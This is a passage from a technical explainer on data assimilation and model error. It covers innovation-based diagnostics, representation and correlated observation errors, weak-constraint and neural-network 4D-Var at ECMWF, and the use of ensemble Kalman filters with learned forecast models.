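and it should average 1. In the worked example it averages about 27 after 100 steps without inflation, an unmistakable warning, and 1.09 with inflation. It gives much less warning early on. After ten steps without inflation, the typical error is already 0.58 against a stated 0.30, but the statistic averages only 1.3. Single values vary by about 1.4 even in a healthy filter, so the observation noise hides the problem. The plain average of the innovations is a useful second check. In the inflated filter it settles at 0.5 instead of zero, which reveals the steady lag that the normalised statistic nearly misses.

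A *rank histogram* tests the whole ensemble. For each observation, the forecaster adds simulated observation noise to the members' predictions, sorts them and records where the real observation falls among them. Nine members give ten positions, and over many cycles each should come up equally often. Too many observations at both ends mean the spread is too small, and too many in the middle mean it is too large. In the worked example without inflation, nearly every late observation would fall above all nine members, which indicates a lag as well as too little spread.

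For particle filters, a common measure is the effective number of particles, $1/\sum_i w_i^2$, where $w_i$ are the weights. The three candidates in the thermometer example have weights of about 0.98, 0.02 and almost zero, so their effective number is 1.04. The effective number can be high even when the filter is wrong, because particles that all sit close together in the wrong place fit the observation almost equally badly and keep similar weights.

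Averages over a whole system can also hide faults. In Gilpin's variance-conserving case, places with too much spread would offset places with too little, so a combined rank histogram or average could look close to normal. Forecasters therefore need to compute these statistics separately by region, variable and season. Even then, innovations test only what the instruments measure. Gottwald and Majda's filter observed one variable in five, and the false covariances caused errors in the unobserved variables.

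## How can a wrong model be told apart from a bad observation?

When a filter's forecasts keep missing the observations by more than they should, the model may be worse than the filter assumes, or the observations may be. The size of the misses does not show which. If the background and observation errors are independent, the variance of the innovations is simply their sum:

$$\overline{d^2} = P^b + R$$

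In the thermometer example, the background variance of 4 and the observation error variance of 1 sum to 5. A background variance of 1 and an observation error variance of 4 would fit equally well, but the gain would be 0.2 instead of 0.8.

Either mistake leaves an analysis error variance of 2.6, when the right gain would have given 0.8. If the true error variances are 4 for the background and 1 for the observation, a gain of 0.2 still improves on the background, but if they are 1 and 4, a gain of 0.8 makes the estimate worse than ignoring the thermometer. Bormann (2026), in *Observation errors*, a training lecture at ECMWF, therefore advises that it is safer to assume too large an observation error than too small. That advice concerns a single update. Over many cycles, a gain that is too low can lead to filter divergence.

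Error bars can be wrong even when the ratio of model error variance to observation error variance is right. In *A Review of Innovation-Based Methods to Jointly Estimate Model and Observation Error*, Tandeo, Ailliot and colleagues (2018) simulated a slowly varying number with both variances equal to 1. With the correct variances, their 95% intervals contained the truth 95% of the time. When they made both variances too small in the same proportion, the estimates stayed the same but the intervals contained the truth only 36% of the time. With both too large, the intervals contained it 100% of the time. The innovation variance can reveal these two errors because the sum of the variances is wrong, but finding how that sum divides between model and observation error takes further information.

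### Patterns in the innovations

Some of that information is in the order of the innovations. When the gain is right, successive innovations are uncorrelated. When it is too low, much of each background error survives into the next cycle, so one positive innovation tends to follow another. When it is too high, the filter overshoots and the signs tend to alternate. Tandeo and colleagues trace the use of these correlations to work by Mehra in 1970. For a single number that the model holds constant, the relation is

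$$\overline{d_k d_{k-1}} = P^b - K\,\overline{d^2}$$

Suppose the filter uses a gain of 0.2 and its innovations have a variance of 5. If forecast error contributes 1 of that variance and observation error contributes 4, the average product of successive innovations is $1 - 0.2 \times 5 = 0$. If the contributions are reversed, the average product is 3, a correlation of 0.6. A few dozen cycles are enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.6 from zero.

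The best gain is then about 0.67 rather than 0.8, because raising the gain also improves later backgrounds. The example's numbers imply a model error variance of 1.4 per step, so the background variance settles at about 2.1.

This method assumes that neither the model error nor the observation error persists from one cycle to the next. A thermometer whose error drifts slowly also produces innovations of the same sign, and the method would wrongly attribute them to the background and raise the gain. In large systems, the innovations can determine only a limited number of the entries in $Q$.

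Comparing nearby instruments provides a different test. Suppose two thermometers in the same grid box have independent errors, and the background has the same error at both. Any covariance between their innovations then comes from the background error. The covariance will be 4 if the background error variance is 4 and the observation error variance is 1, and it will be 1 if those values are reversed. Bormann describes the general version, the Hollingsworth–Lönnberg method, which sorts many pairs of observations by distance and attributes the variance that nearby pairs share to the background. If the instruments share errors too, as readings from one satellite often do, the method wrongly attributes those shared errors to the background.

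### The Desroziers diagnostics

Weather centres also use a check that costs almost nothing, because it needs only numbers that the assimilation has already produced. Desroziers, Berre and colleagues (2005), in *Diagnosis of observation, background, and analysis error statistics in observation space*, compared each observation with the analysis as well as with the background. In a correctly tuned linear system,

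$$\overline{(y - Hx^a)(y - Hx^b)^T} = R, \qquad \overline{(Hx^a - Hx^b)(y - Hx^b)^T} = HP^bH^T$$

With one thermometer, the observation minus the analysis is $(1-K)d$. The variance of $d$ is 5, so the estimate of $R$ is $(1-K) \times 5$. A filter with a gain of 0.8 gets $R = 1$ and a filter with a gain of 0.2 gets $R = 4$, so each filter's assumption appears to be correct. The formulas hold only if the gain is already right, so in this case they can correct the total variance but not how it is divided between forecast error and observation error.

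Two thermometers in the same grid box give better estimates. Suppose the true background variance is 4 and the true observation error variance is 1, but the filter is set to 1 and 4. The formulas then give a background variance of 1.5 and an observation error variance of 3.5. Recomputing the analyses with these values gives 2.1 and 2.9, then 2.6 and 2.4, and further rounds approach the correct 4 and 1.

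This works only because the researcher assumes that the two thermometers have independent errors. The first round also gives a covariance of 2.5 between those errors, although the true covariance is zero. A researcher who accepted this estimate would have a wrong answer that reproduces the innovations exactly, and further rounds would not correct it.

The diagnostics also assume that background and observation errors are independent and average to zero. Localisation can distort the correlations the diagnostics produce. Bormann recommends comparing several diagnostics, since each relies on different assumptions.

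### Reference instruments and anchor observations

A third measurement with independent errors can settle the split without assuming a gain. Suppose a weather balloon regularly passes the thermometer. The differences between background and thermometer have a variance of 5, those between background and balloon 4.5, and those between thermometer and balloon 1.5. Each figure is the sum of two error variances, so the background's variance is

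$$P^b = \tfrac{1}{2}(5 + 4.5 - 1.5) = 4$$

which leaves 1 for the thermometer and 0.5 for the balloon. Researchers call this *triple collocation*. If the thermometer and the balloon shared an error, they would agree too well with each other, and the calculation would overstate the background's error.

A forecasting centre can also use other centres as a reference. *Behind every forecast* (2026), an article by ECMWF scientists, reports that problems such as ageing sensors or radio interference affect the quality of observations every week and sometimes every day. ECMWF watches for sudden changes in the innovations and compares them with those at other centres that receive the same data. If a change appears at only one centre, the likely cause is that centre's own processing, whereas a change at all of them is more likely to come from the instrument, although different models can share faults.

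If a satellite's temperatures average 1 degree above the background, the satellite may have a warm bias or the model a cold one. ECMWF and other centres use variational bias correction, which estimates the satellite's bias together with the state. With no other data, this method could subtract the whole degree from the satellite readings. The innovations would then average zero even if the model was too cold. Fowler (2025), in *The importance of the timing of anchor observations in 4D variational bias*, explains that satellite data corrected in this way can no longer pull the analysis towards the truth.

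The remedy is to include some *anchor observations*, which have negligible bias and receive no correction. Fowler's examples are balloon-borne radiosondes and radio occultation, which measures how the atmosphere bends signals from navigation satellites. If the anchors average 0.7 degrees above the background and the satellite averages 1 degree above it, the model is 0.7 degrees too cold and the satellite reads 0.3 degrees too warm. Few AI forecasters have an equivalent. An event forecaster could use official results or audited statistics, but these usually arrive late.

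### What counts as observation error

A perfect instrument can still have a large observation error. Janjić, Bormann and colleagues (2018), in *On the representation error in data assimilation*, separate the real state $x$, with all its detail, from $x_r$, the part of it that the model can represent. They also separate the perfect observation operator $H_c$ from the approximate one in use, $H$. The difference between an observation and what the model should predict for it is then

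$$y - H(x_r) = \underbrace{\epsilon_m}_{\text{instrument}} + \underbrace{H_c(x_r) - H(x_r)}_{\text{operator}} + \underbrace{H_c(x) - H_c(x_r)}_{\text{representation}}$$

The operator term includes mistakes in the formulas that turn a model's temperatures into satellite radiation. *Representation error* comes from real detail that the model cannot capture. Janjić and colleagues use the term more broadly, for everything except instrument error. They also add a term for faulty processing, such as when software misses a cloud and passes the reading on as clear sky.

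The size of these errors can change with the weather. Some satellite winds come from tracking clouds, and the processing may assign a cloud to the wrong height. Bormann estimates the resulting wind error as the height error multiplied by the change of wind with height. A height error of 50 hPa adds a wind error of only 1 metre per second where the wind changes by 0.02 metres per second per hPa, but 5 metres per second where it changes by 0.1.

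Ocean eddies show how large representation error can be. Satellite altimeters measure sea level to within 2–4 cm, but a model's grid can be too coarse to represent an eddy. Oke and Sakov (2008), in *Representation Error of Oceanic Observations for Data Assimilation*, averaged a week of altimeter readings in each grid cell and measured how far the individual readings departed from the average. On a one-third-degree grid, the representation error was 6–10 cm in the major boundary currents, such as the Gulf Stream. They think this method somewhat overestimates the error, partly because it counts real changes during the week as error.

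Suppose the background error is 5 cm, the instrument error 3 cm and the representation error 8 cm, and an eddy raises one reading by 20 cm. The correction then depends on how the engineer classifies the eddy:

| Treatment of the eddy | Background variance | Observation error variance | Gain | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 25 | 9 | 0.74 | 14.7 cm |
| Representation error | 25 | 73 | 0.26 | 5.1 cm |
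| Model error | 89 | 9 | 0.91 | 18.2 cm |

Oke and Sakov stress that representation error should make the analysis follow the observations less closely, while model error should make it follow them more closely. Whether to treat a mismatch as one or the other depends on what the model is supposed to estimate. If the model's sea level is an average over a wide cell, a single eddy should hardly change it. The designer of a robot's world model makes a similar choice when the camera shows detail that the latent state cannot hold.

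Oke and Sakov also tried different estimates of representation error in an Australian ocean forecasting system, whose grid was coarse in the North Atlantic and fine around Australia. When they assumed no representation error, one or two readings created large features in the coarse region. When they assumed 10 cm everywhere, small features nearly disappeared around Australia. Estimates that varied from place to place avoided both problems, although they judged this from maps of the corrections and did not test the resulting forecasts.

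Ignoring representation error can also lead to false conclusions about the world. Janjić and colleagues describe a study that used 80 monitoring stations to estimate carbon monoxide emissions in France. The model's 25 km resolution was too coarse to reproduce the peaks that stations recorded near busy roads and industry, so 4D-Var artificially raised its emission estimates to match them. The researchers then also estimated one number for each station, describing how strongly local sources affected it. This removed most of the bias and considerably improved the forecasts.

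### Ten reports with a shared error

Observation errors are often correlated, and a filter that treats them as independent gives them too much weight. If $n$ reports each have an error variance of $\sigma^2$ and every pair has a correlation of $c$, their mean has an error variance of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)c\bigr]$$

If ten reports each have a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their mean is $0.1 \times 5.5 = 0.55$. It would be 0.1 if the reports were independent. The mean of two independent reports has a variance of 0.5, so the ten correlated reports are worth slightly less than two independent ones. Adding more reports of the same kind cannot bring the variance below 0.5. Overlapping news reports create the same problem for an event forecaster.

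If the background variance is 4, treating the ten reports as independent barely worsens the estimate. The actual error variance is 0.53, compared with 0.48 with the correct gain. But the filter calculates a variance of 0.098, less than a fifth of the actual one. If the background variance is 0.2, the same mistake makes the estimate less accurate than it would be without the reports, raising the error variance from 0.2 to 0.27.

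Bormann shows this happening with IASI, a satellite instrument that measures infrared radiation in many channels. When ECMWF ignored the correlations between channels and did nothing to compensate, assimilating IASI data worsened the humidity analysis of the upper troposphere.

One remedy is to discard data. Bormann cites research in which the best results came from keeping observations far enough apart for their error correlation to fall to about 0.15–0.2. Another remedy is to assume a larger error for each report. In the example of ten reports, assuming a variance of 5.5 for each would give their mean the correct variance of 0.55.

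However, enlarging the assumed errors loses information about the differences between observations. If two reports each have an error variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, part of the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other, and the difference has an error variance of 1. A filter that assumes independent errors with a variance of 5.5 gives the difference a variance of 11. Putting the correlations into $R$ keeps this information, and most weather centres now do so for the channels of infrared sounders such as IASI. The correlations have to be reliable, because including them makes the filter give much more weight to small differences between channels.

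### Adding a correction to the model

Model error can also be random or systematic. Random error pushes the state in a different direction at each step, and $Q$ describes its typical size. Systematic error, or model bias, pushes the state in the same direction every time. Inflation can help compensate for either kind by keeping the gain high, but it does not remove the error from the model.

*Weak-constraint 4D-Var* estimates the push itself. Where standard 4D-Var adjusts only the starting state, the version that ECMWF uses also adds an unknown correction $\eta$ to every step in the window:

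$$x_k = M(x_{k-1}) + \eta$$

The misfits to the observations now come from this corrected model, and the cost function $J$ gains one term, a penalty for the correction:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\eta - \eta^b)^T Q^{-1}(\eta - \eta^b)$$

Here $\eta^b$ is the previous estimate of the correction, and $Q$ describes how far the new estimate may depart from it. Suppose the model holds the temperature constant while four successive readings are 0, 1, 2 and 3°C. If the background has little weight, standard 4D-Var chooses a constant 1.5°C, which is 1.5°C too warm at the start and equally too cold at the end. Weak-constraint 4D-Var can fit all four readings by starting at 0°C and adding a correction of 1°C per step. It would make the same correction if the air had stayed at 0°C and the thermometer had drifted, so it needs anchor observations, as bias correction does.

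*How to deal with model error in data assimilation*, by Goddard, Laloyaux and colleagues, describes an early version of weak-constraint 4D-Var that ECMWF confined to the upper stratosphere, above the 40 hPa level. Lower down, the method was likely to mistake errors in aircraft observations for model error. ECMWF later acknowledged that weak-constraint 4D-Var had run for some years without significantly improving analyses or forecasts.

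The revised version used a difference in scale to separate model error from background error. According to slides by Laloyaux, radio occultation data showed that the model's errors in the stratosphere covered large areas, while ECMWF's ensemble showed that background errors covered small ones. The centre set $Q$ and $B$ so that a misfit over a whole region mainly changes $\eta$, and a local misfit mainly changes the starting state. The method would work less well if both kinds of error had the same scale.

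In tests against radiosondes and radio occultation, the new version cut the temperature bias in the stratosphere by up to half, from 0.6 to 0.3°C. The root-mean-square error fell by only 6%, because most of that error came from random differences. ECMWF put the method into operation above the 100 hPa level on 30 June 2020. The same upgrade also improved the model's treatment of vertical motion, so the operational record since then reflects both changes.

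Holm, also at ECMWF, links part of the correction to atmospheric gravity waves that the model fails to produce above strong storms. The correction can also respond to unusual conditions. Laloyaux (2021) reported that it captured and partly removed the model's bias during a sudden warming of the polar stratosphere.

ECMWF estimates one constant correction for each 12-hour window and uses it as the starting estimate for the next window. *Exploring the structure of time-correlated model errors in the ECMWF Data Assimilation* (2021) finds this reasonable in the stratosphere but less so in the troposphere below. Applying the correction while the model runs inside the assimilation system gives forecasts a better starting point but does not fix the forecast model. Researchers can also train a neural network to supply corrections.

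Estimating observation bias and model bias together is harder than estimating either alone, because each correction can absorb the other's error. Francis's doctoral thesis (2023) addresses this problem and notes that the standard methods each deal with one kind of bias. In *Towards an unbiased stratospheric analysis*, Laloyaux calls the importance of anchor data for weak-constraint 4D-Var "indisputable".

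### When the model cannot hold the correction

Such a correction helps only if the model can keep the improved state. Shevchenko and Crisan (2025), in *Data assimilation for energy-aware hybrid models*, tested a model that could not. They simulated an idealised three-layer Gulf Stream on a 7.5 km grid and treated the result as the truth. The forecast model used the same equations on a 30 km grid. That grid was fine enough to show the strong jet and vortices of the true flow, but the model lost too much energy to maintain them in long runs.

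They started the coarse model close to the truth and assimilated simulated current measurements once a day for 90 days. The densest network had 961 points in each layer. They based the observation error on how much the currents varied within each grid cell, to account for representation error. Their particle filter used *tempering*, which applies the observations in stages so that a few particles do not immediately take all the weight.

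Assimilation narrowed the ensemble, but the ensemble's error soon rose to about the same level as without assimilation, because each correction faded before the next observations arrived. In the individual runs that Shevchenko and Crisan show, the flow became smoother and lost its vortices sooner than in a run with no observations. They conclude that assimilation sped up the model's collapse "toward a biased, low-energy state", which the coarse model takes almost five years to reach on its own.

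Shevchenko and Crisan then tried a *hybrid model*, which adds a term that restores energy at selected scales. The term nudges the model towards states in a one-year record of the true flow that are similar to the current state. Daily assimilation from the dense network now reduced both the error and the spread, and the jet and vortices lasted the full 90 days. A network covering only the Gulf Stream, with about a third as many points, did equally well. The benefit shrank when observations came every two or four days.

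The comparison does not isolate the effect of assimilation on a better model, because the two models used different random disturbances and the hybrid also received a year of data from the simulated truth. No such complete record exists for a real ocean, so the gains there could be smaller.

The hybrid also failed when the filter used observations of only the surface layer. Its error was similar to or slightly larger than that of the coarse model with no assimilation. The surface currents improved at first, but the deeper layers did not change to match. This mismatch distorted the vortices, and after 45 days the small-scale structure had deteriorated.

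## Can observations repair the model itself, as well as its current state?

Observations can correct a model if the filter treats the uncertain parts of the model as extra state variables. This is *state augmentation*. The engineer appends the unknown parameters $\lambda$ to the state $x$, and each ensemble member carries its own parameter values. No instrument measures the parameters, so the filter corrects them through their covariance with the things it does observe:

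$$\lambda^a = \lambda^b + P^b_{\lambda x} H^T (H P^b_{xx} H^T + R)^{-1}(y - Hx^b)$$

Suppose the parameter is a warming rate in degrees per step. Ensemble members with a higher rate predict higher temperatures, so the rate and the temperature have a positive covariance, say 0.5. If the predicted temperature has a variance of 4, the thermometer has an error variance of 1, and the reading is 3 degrees above the prediction, the rate rises by $0.5/(4+1) \times 3 = 0.3$. The same observation raises the temperature estimate by 2.4 degrees. *Two-state filtering for joint state-parameter estimation*, a 2014 paper, describes the parameter update as a linear regression on the correction to the state. Calculated that way, the rate also rises by $0.5/4 \times 2.4 = 0.3$.

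This can remove the persistent error of the earlier model, whose ten-step forecasts were 10.25 degrees too cold because it missed a warming of 1 degree per step. If the filter keeps its gain of 0.8 for the temperature and also estimates the warming rate, starting from zero, with a gain of 0.1, the estimate reaches 0.75 degrees per step after ten observations and 0.94 after twenty. A ten-step forecast made after the twentieth observation is about 0.6 degrees too cold.

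The update assumes that parameters and observations have a roughly linear, Gaussian relationship. Tandeo and colleagues report that the update fails for variance parameters such as $Q$ and $R$. A larger $Q$ makes both positive and negative errors larger, so $Q$ has no consistent covariance with the state for the filter to use.

### Why parameters stop learning

Each forecast step spreads the ensemble's temperatures apart again but leaves its constant parameters unchanged. Each observation therefore narrows the spread of the parameters, and nothing widens it again, as in the earlier filter that assumed no model error. If the variances are the same as in that example and the observations are in effect direct readings of the parameter, the gain is again about 0.01 after 100 readings. If the true value then jumps by 1, the filter needs another 101 readings to move its estimate halfway to the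 new value.

The usual remedy is additive inflation, which adds a little artificial noise to each member's parameter at every step. Noise with a variance of 0.01 per step keeps the gain near 0.095, so the estimate covers half the jump in seven readings. But if the parameter is constant, the estimate's typical error settles at 0.22 instead of continuing to fall.

The noise is difficult to choose, and Tandeo and colleagues warn that it introduces a bias that is hard to quantify. Multiplicative inflation can have a similar effect to adding noise, but in *Transmission matrix parameter estimation of COVID-19 evolution with age compartments* (2023), separate inflation factors for the epidemic's state and its parameters led to divergence or poor estimates. The researchers instead gave each ensemble member's parameters a correlated random walk. *Ensemble-Based Data Assimilation for Material Model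 Characterization in High-Velocity Impact* (2025) proposes widening the parameter ensemble only when its spread has collapsed and the filter shows signs of inconsistency.

*Nested ensemble Kalman filter for static parameter inference in nonlinear state-space models* (Golightly, Heaps and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that estimates parameters without the linear update. It runs a separate ensemble Kalman filter for each candidate parameter value and weights each candidate by how well its filter predicts the observations. When a few candidates hold most of the weight, the method proposes new values and tests them by rerunning the filter on all the past data. Rerunning the filter takes a lot of computation, and Golightly and colleagues expect the method to help most when a model has few parameters and a large state.

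### When two parameters cannot be told apart

Suppose sunshine and a radiator both warm a room, and the model has an uncertain heating rate for each. During the day, a thermometer measures only their combined effect. If the two rates have the same variance and independent errors, a reading warmer than forecast raises both equally, even if only the radiator's rate was too low. More daytime readings will make the sum accurate but cannot separate the two rates, and artificial noise lets them drift in opposite directions. Forecasts stay good until sunset. Night readings would have separated the rates, because only the radiator heats the room then.

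A robot that only pushes a mug has the same difficulty, because the resistance depends on the mug's weight multiplied by the friction coefficient. Lifting the mug once would give the weight.

*Analysis increments for model bias diagnosis and correction* (Bach, 2026) proves a general limit for linear models with a constant bias. In a simple example, there are two towns, and only the first has a thermometer. Each town keeps half of its departure from normal temperature at every step, and the first also receives half of the second's. If the model adds 0.5 degrees too much per step in the second town and 0.5 too little in the first, the modelled second town settles 1 degree too warm, and the extra warmth it sends to the first exactly cancels the error there. The thermometer readings then fit this model as well as they fit the correct one, so no method that uses only those readings can detect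 the fault.

Observations can still reveal some faults in unobserved places. If the model were wrong only in the second town, the error would spread to the first and appear in the innovations. Bach also notes that nonlinear dynamics can expose some of the hidden biases, because the effect of a constant shift then varies with the state.

### Learning all of the dynamics

A filter that can estimate one warming rate can in principle estimate every coefficient of a model. *Online learning of both state and dynamics using ensemble Kalman filters* (Bocquet, Farchi and Malartic, 2020) tested this on the Lorenz 96 model, which has 40 variables arranged in a ring. The surrogate model computed each variable's rate of change from a polynomial in that variable and its four nearest neighbours, using the same 18 coefficients for every variable. The filter estimated these coefficients together with the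 state.

The number of coefficients determines how large the ensemble must be. In Lorenz 96, errors grow or persist in 14 directions. Each constant coefficient adds another direction in which errors persist, so without localisation the filter needs about

$$14 + 18 + 1 = 33$$

members. In the experiments, smaller ensembles gave results that depended strongly on the initial guess. With about 36 members, the filter was as accurate as one that knew the true equations. Localising the state, but not the coefficients, reduced the requirement to about 24, compared with 5 to 8 when the equations were known.

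These conditions were favourable because the polynomial could represent the true equations exactly, the filter received observations of all 40 variables, and the initial coefficients were fairly close to the true ones. When the initial errors were larger, with a standard deviation of 1 or more, the filter sometimes diverged. The rule for ensemble size also makes the method impractical for large neural networks, since a network with a million weights would need an ensemble of more than a million members.

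Gradient-based training avoids this requirement. Zinchenko and Greenberg (2024), in *Combined Optimization of Dynamics and Assimilation with End-to-End Learning on Sparse Observations*, introduced a method called CODA, in which a neural network estimates the state $\hat{x}_t$ from a window of observations. The method trains this network and the unknown parts of the forecast model $M$ together, by minimising the average of

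$$\sum_{i=0}^{w}\lVert y_{t+i}-H_{t+i}(M^{i}(\hat x_t))\rVert^2+\alpha\,\lVert \hat x_{t+w}-M^{w}(\hat x_t)\rVert^2$$

where $M^i$ runs the model for $i$ steps. The sum penalises forecasts that miss the observations. The last term penalises disagreement between a forecast for time $t+w$ and the network's own estimate from the observations around that time. Training never uses the true states.

Zinchenko and Greenberg hid 75% of the Lorenz 96 variables and added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the rest. CODA still recovered values close to the true forcing $F$ in tests with values from 4 to 12. They then used a version with 360 fast variables that influence 36 slow ones, and gave CODA no observations of the fast variables. A second neural network learned the fast variables' average effect on the slow ones. Forecasts from the corrected model stayed better than a random guess for more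 than 5 time units, compared with about 4 without the correction.

CODA also produced better analyses than an ensemble Kalman smoother when both used the model without the fast variables. However, CODA's network had adapted to that model's errors during training, while the smoother could not learn them.

The original CODA gives no error bars. Frion and Greenberg (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware data assimilation through variational inference*, made the network output a mean and a standard deviation for each variable. The ratio of spread to error was 1.000 after training on three million time steps, but 0.73 after training on ten thousand, which means the error bars were too narrow. The ratio also depends on the weight of the consistency term. On a medium-sized dataset, it was 1.035 with a weight of 0.5 and 0.82 with a weight of 0.1, and removing the term made the spread collapse to zero. Frion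 and Greenberg gave the method the exact dynamics, so they did not test whether its error bars remain correct when it is also learning the model.

### Training a correction inside 4D-Var

ECMWF keeps its physics-based model and trains a neural network to correct it. In *NN 4D-Var*, a variant of weak-constraint 4D-Var, the network computes the correction from the current state, and the assimilation adjusts the network's weights $\lambda$ along with the starting state:

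$$J(\lambda,x_0)=\tfrac12\lVert x_0-x^b\rVert^2_{B^{-1}}+\tfrac12\lVert\lambda-\lambda^b\rVert^2_{P_\lambda^{-1}}+\tfrac12\sum_k\lVert y_k-H_k(M_{k:0}(\lambda,x_0))\rVert^2_{R_k^{-1}}$$

Here $\lVert v\rVert^2_{A}$ means $v^T A v$, and $M_{k:0}$ now includes the network's correction. $P_\lambda$ limits how far the weights can move in one window. The new weights become the background for the next window.

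Farchi, Bocquet and colleagues tested this in ECMWF's forecasting system with a network of about 1.2 million weights (*Online model error correction with neural networks*, 2024). They first trained it offline on several years of *analysis increments*, the differences between each analysis and its background, then let 4D-Var continue the training online during the summer of 2022. Compared with the offline network, the online training cut temperature errors above the 100 hPa level by up to 30% in the northern hemisphere, but changed little below that level. Results depended on the standard deviation assigned to the weights in $P_\lambda$. A value of 0.001 led to signs of overfitting, 0.0001 had little effect, and 0.0005 worked best.

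Those forecasts used weights the system had just updated. Farchi, Chrust and colleagues (2026), in *Batched NN 4D-Var*, tested whether a network trained offline on observations from 2024 would also improve forecasts for 2025. It reduced errors in 2025 by up to about 4%, with the largest gains one or two days into the forecast. Further training on the 2024 windows in date order made the 2025 forecasts steadily worse.

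The most striking failure came from a version that took its starting state from an existing analysis and adjusted only the weights, using windows of 48 hours instead of 12. In 2024 it cut errors in the height of the 500 hPa pressure level by more than 10% up to day 3, but in 2025 the benefit disappeared. Part of the 2024 gain was unrealistic, because the windows included observations made after the forecasts had started.

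Training in date order can do harm. Suppose the model needs a correction of +1 in one half of the year and −1 in the other, and the system learns a single number. If training ends in the +1 half, the number will be near +1, and its mean squared error over a whole year will be about 2, compared with 1 for no correction. The ECMWF network receives the date as an input, so it could represent both seasons, but training on one season may overwrite what it learned from another. Farchi and colleagues point out that a smaller $P_\lambda$ would make the network retain earlier training for longer but learn more slowly.

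They therefore chose windows from 2024 in random order. In the main version, eight windows each propose a change to the weights, and the system applies the average:

$$\lambda^a=\lambda^b+\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\delta\lambda_i$$

When $P_\lambda$ is small, each proposed change is close to a gradient descent step, so the method resembles ordinary neural-network training on small batches. Forecasts for 2025 now improved as training continued, adding to the offline network's gains. Using one random window at a time also helped, especially for temperature, although progress was noisier. This suggests that the order of the windows mattered, not only the larger amount of data that batches of eight can process.

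The gains were clearest in the stratosphere. Winds at 500 hPa kept the same distribution of kinetic energy as in the uncorrected model, so the gains did not come from blurring the forecasts. The correction adds less than 3% to the computation needed for a forecast. But with random order, the method can't follow a change as it happens, so it repairs recurring faults better than new ones.

### Corrections that fit the wrong fault

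The main objection to these methods is that a correction can improve the fit to the observations without repairing the model. Bach shows that the average analysis increment is

$$\overline{x^a-x^b}=K(b_o-Hb^*)$$

where $b_o$ is the average observation error and $b^*$ the average background error. A correction based on increments therefore mixes the two.

Suppose the model is perfect, half of any departure from normal temperature survives each step, the gain is 0.8, and the thermometer reads 1 degree too warm. The faulty readings hold the background 0.44 degrees too warm, and the increments average +0.44. Adding 0.44 degrees per step to the model has these effects:

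| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Average innovation | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Actual background error | 0.44 | 0.94 |
| Actual error of long forecasts | 0 | 0.89 |
| Long forecasts' apparent error against the same thermometer | 1 | 0.11 |

The correction has damaged a perfect model, yet every check against the faulty thermometer shows an improvement. Anchor observations would reveal the damage, but new data from the same thermometer would not.

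Errors in the starting state can also carry over into the model correction. Farchi and colleagues fixed the starting state partly to prevent this. Their method uses each observation twice, once to produce the analysis and once to train the weights, and they leave open whether it is truly Bayesian. Any remaining error in the analysis can still distort the network's training.

The meaning of the increments can also change with the assimilation method. Most of the offline training data in the 2024 study came from standard 4D-Var, but the test data came from weak-constraint 4D-Var, which had already removed some of the model error between 10 and 100 hPa. At those heights, the network's predicted temperature increments were worse than no correction. For the 2026 study, ECMWF produced a separate set of analyses with standard 4D-Var and a single version of the model.

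One way to detect a correction that merely offsets one error with another is to check forecasts against independent observations as well as analyses, because analyses share the assimilation system's errors. Farchi and colleagues did this in 2024 and found improvements through most of the atmosphere, although temperature forecasts at 850 hPa became slightly worse at short range. Humidity, cloud and rainfall forecasts outside the tropics also improved, even though the network did not correct those variables directly. Those improvements would have been less likely if the correction had merely offset other errors.

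Forecasts for an unseen year test whether the correction has learned a recurring fault, and the networks trained in date order failed that test. Even a correction that passes may have learned observation bias, because the same instruments may have the same bias the following year. In simulations, researchers can compare the correction with the fault itself. CODA's learned term closely matched the average effect of the missing fast variables, but was too high at one extreme and too low at the other.

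The ECMWF correction also made forecasts worse in the tropics. Farchi and colleagues switched it off between 30°S and 30°N, but forecasts still worsened most there. They suspect that the network needs humidity as an input, more frequent updates, and information from neighbouring columns of air.

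## Do the standard filters still work when the forecast model is learned?

ECMWF's network only corrects a physics-based model, but a filter can also use a learned model alone, which takes far less computation. *Balancing Accuracy and Speed* (van der Voort, Verlaan and Kekkonen, 2025) lists reported speed-ups of 144 to 80,000 times over ECMWF's physics-based model, although part of the gain comes from running the learned models on graphics processors. Speed-ups of that size would allow much larger ensembles.

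A theorem and a two-year run with real observations indicate that the ensemble Kalman filter can work with a learned model. Its estimates are more reliable than its error bars, because learned models respond differently from the atmosphere to small changes in the state.

### A guarantee that needs only one good step

Sanz-Alonso and Waniorek (2024), in *Long-Time Accuracy of Ensemble Kalman Filters for Chaotic and Machine-Learned Dynamical Systems*, proved that a filter can stay accurate indefinitely with a surrogate model that forecasts well over a single assimilation cycle. Let $M$ be the true dynamics, $M^s$ the surrogate, $k$ the number of observed dimensions, and $\Pi x$ the observed part of the state $x$, so that $(I-\Pi)x$ is the unobserved part. The theorem has five conditions:

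- The true system has a bounded region that every trajectory enters and never leaves. Within it, one step of either model can stretch the difference between two states by only a limited factor.
- The unobserved part contracts. For any two states $u$ and $v$ in the region, some $\gamma < 1$ and $\beta \ge 0$ satisfy
$$\lVert (I-\Pi)(M(u)-M(v))\rVert^2 \le \gamma\left(\lVert u-v\rVert^2 + \beta\lVert \Pi(u-v)\rVert^2\right)$$
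- The surrogate is accurate where nothing is observed, so that $\lVert (I-\Pi)(M^s(u)-M(u))\rVert \le \delta$ with a small $\delta$. Its error in the observed part only has to be bounded.
- The ensemble has at least $6k$ members.
- The filter inflates the background by adding noise of variance $a$ in every observed direction, and $a$ is large enough.

If the observation noise has size $\epsilon$, the analysis mean $\bar x^a_j$ then satisfies

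$$\limsup_{j\to\infty}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \bar x^a_j - x_j\rVert \le C(\epsilon+\delta)$$

In the long run, the average error is at most a constant times the sum of the observation noise and the surrogate's one-step error.

The contraction condition is the most demanding. It requires that two states that agree in every observed variable become more alike in the unobserved ones, so good observations also reduce the error in variables they don't measure. Chaotic systems can meet this condition. Lorenz 96 does when observations cover two of every three variables at short enough intervals, and a two-dimensional fluid does when they cover enough of the large scales.

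The proof handles the two parts of the state differently. Strong inflation brings the gain in the observed directions close to 1, so the analysis there nearly copies the observations, however poor the surrogate's forecast was. In the unobserved part, the true dynamics shrink the old error and the surrogate adds at most $\delta$. Together these give

$$e_j \le r\,e_{j-1} + c\,(\epsilon+\delta), \qquad r = \tfrac{1}{2}(1+\sqrt{\gamma}) < 1$$

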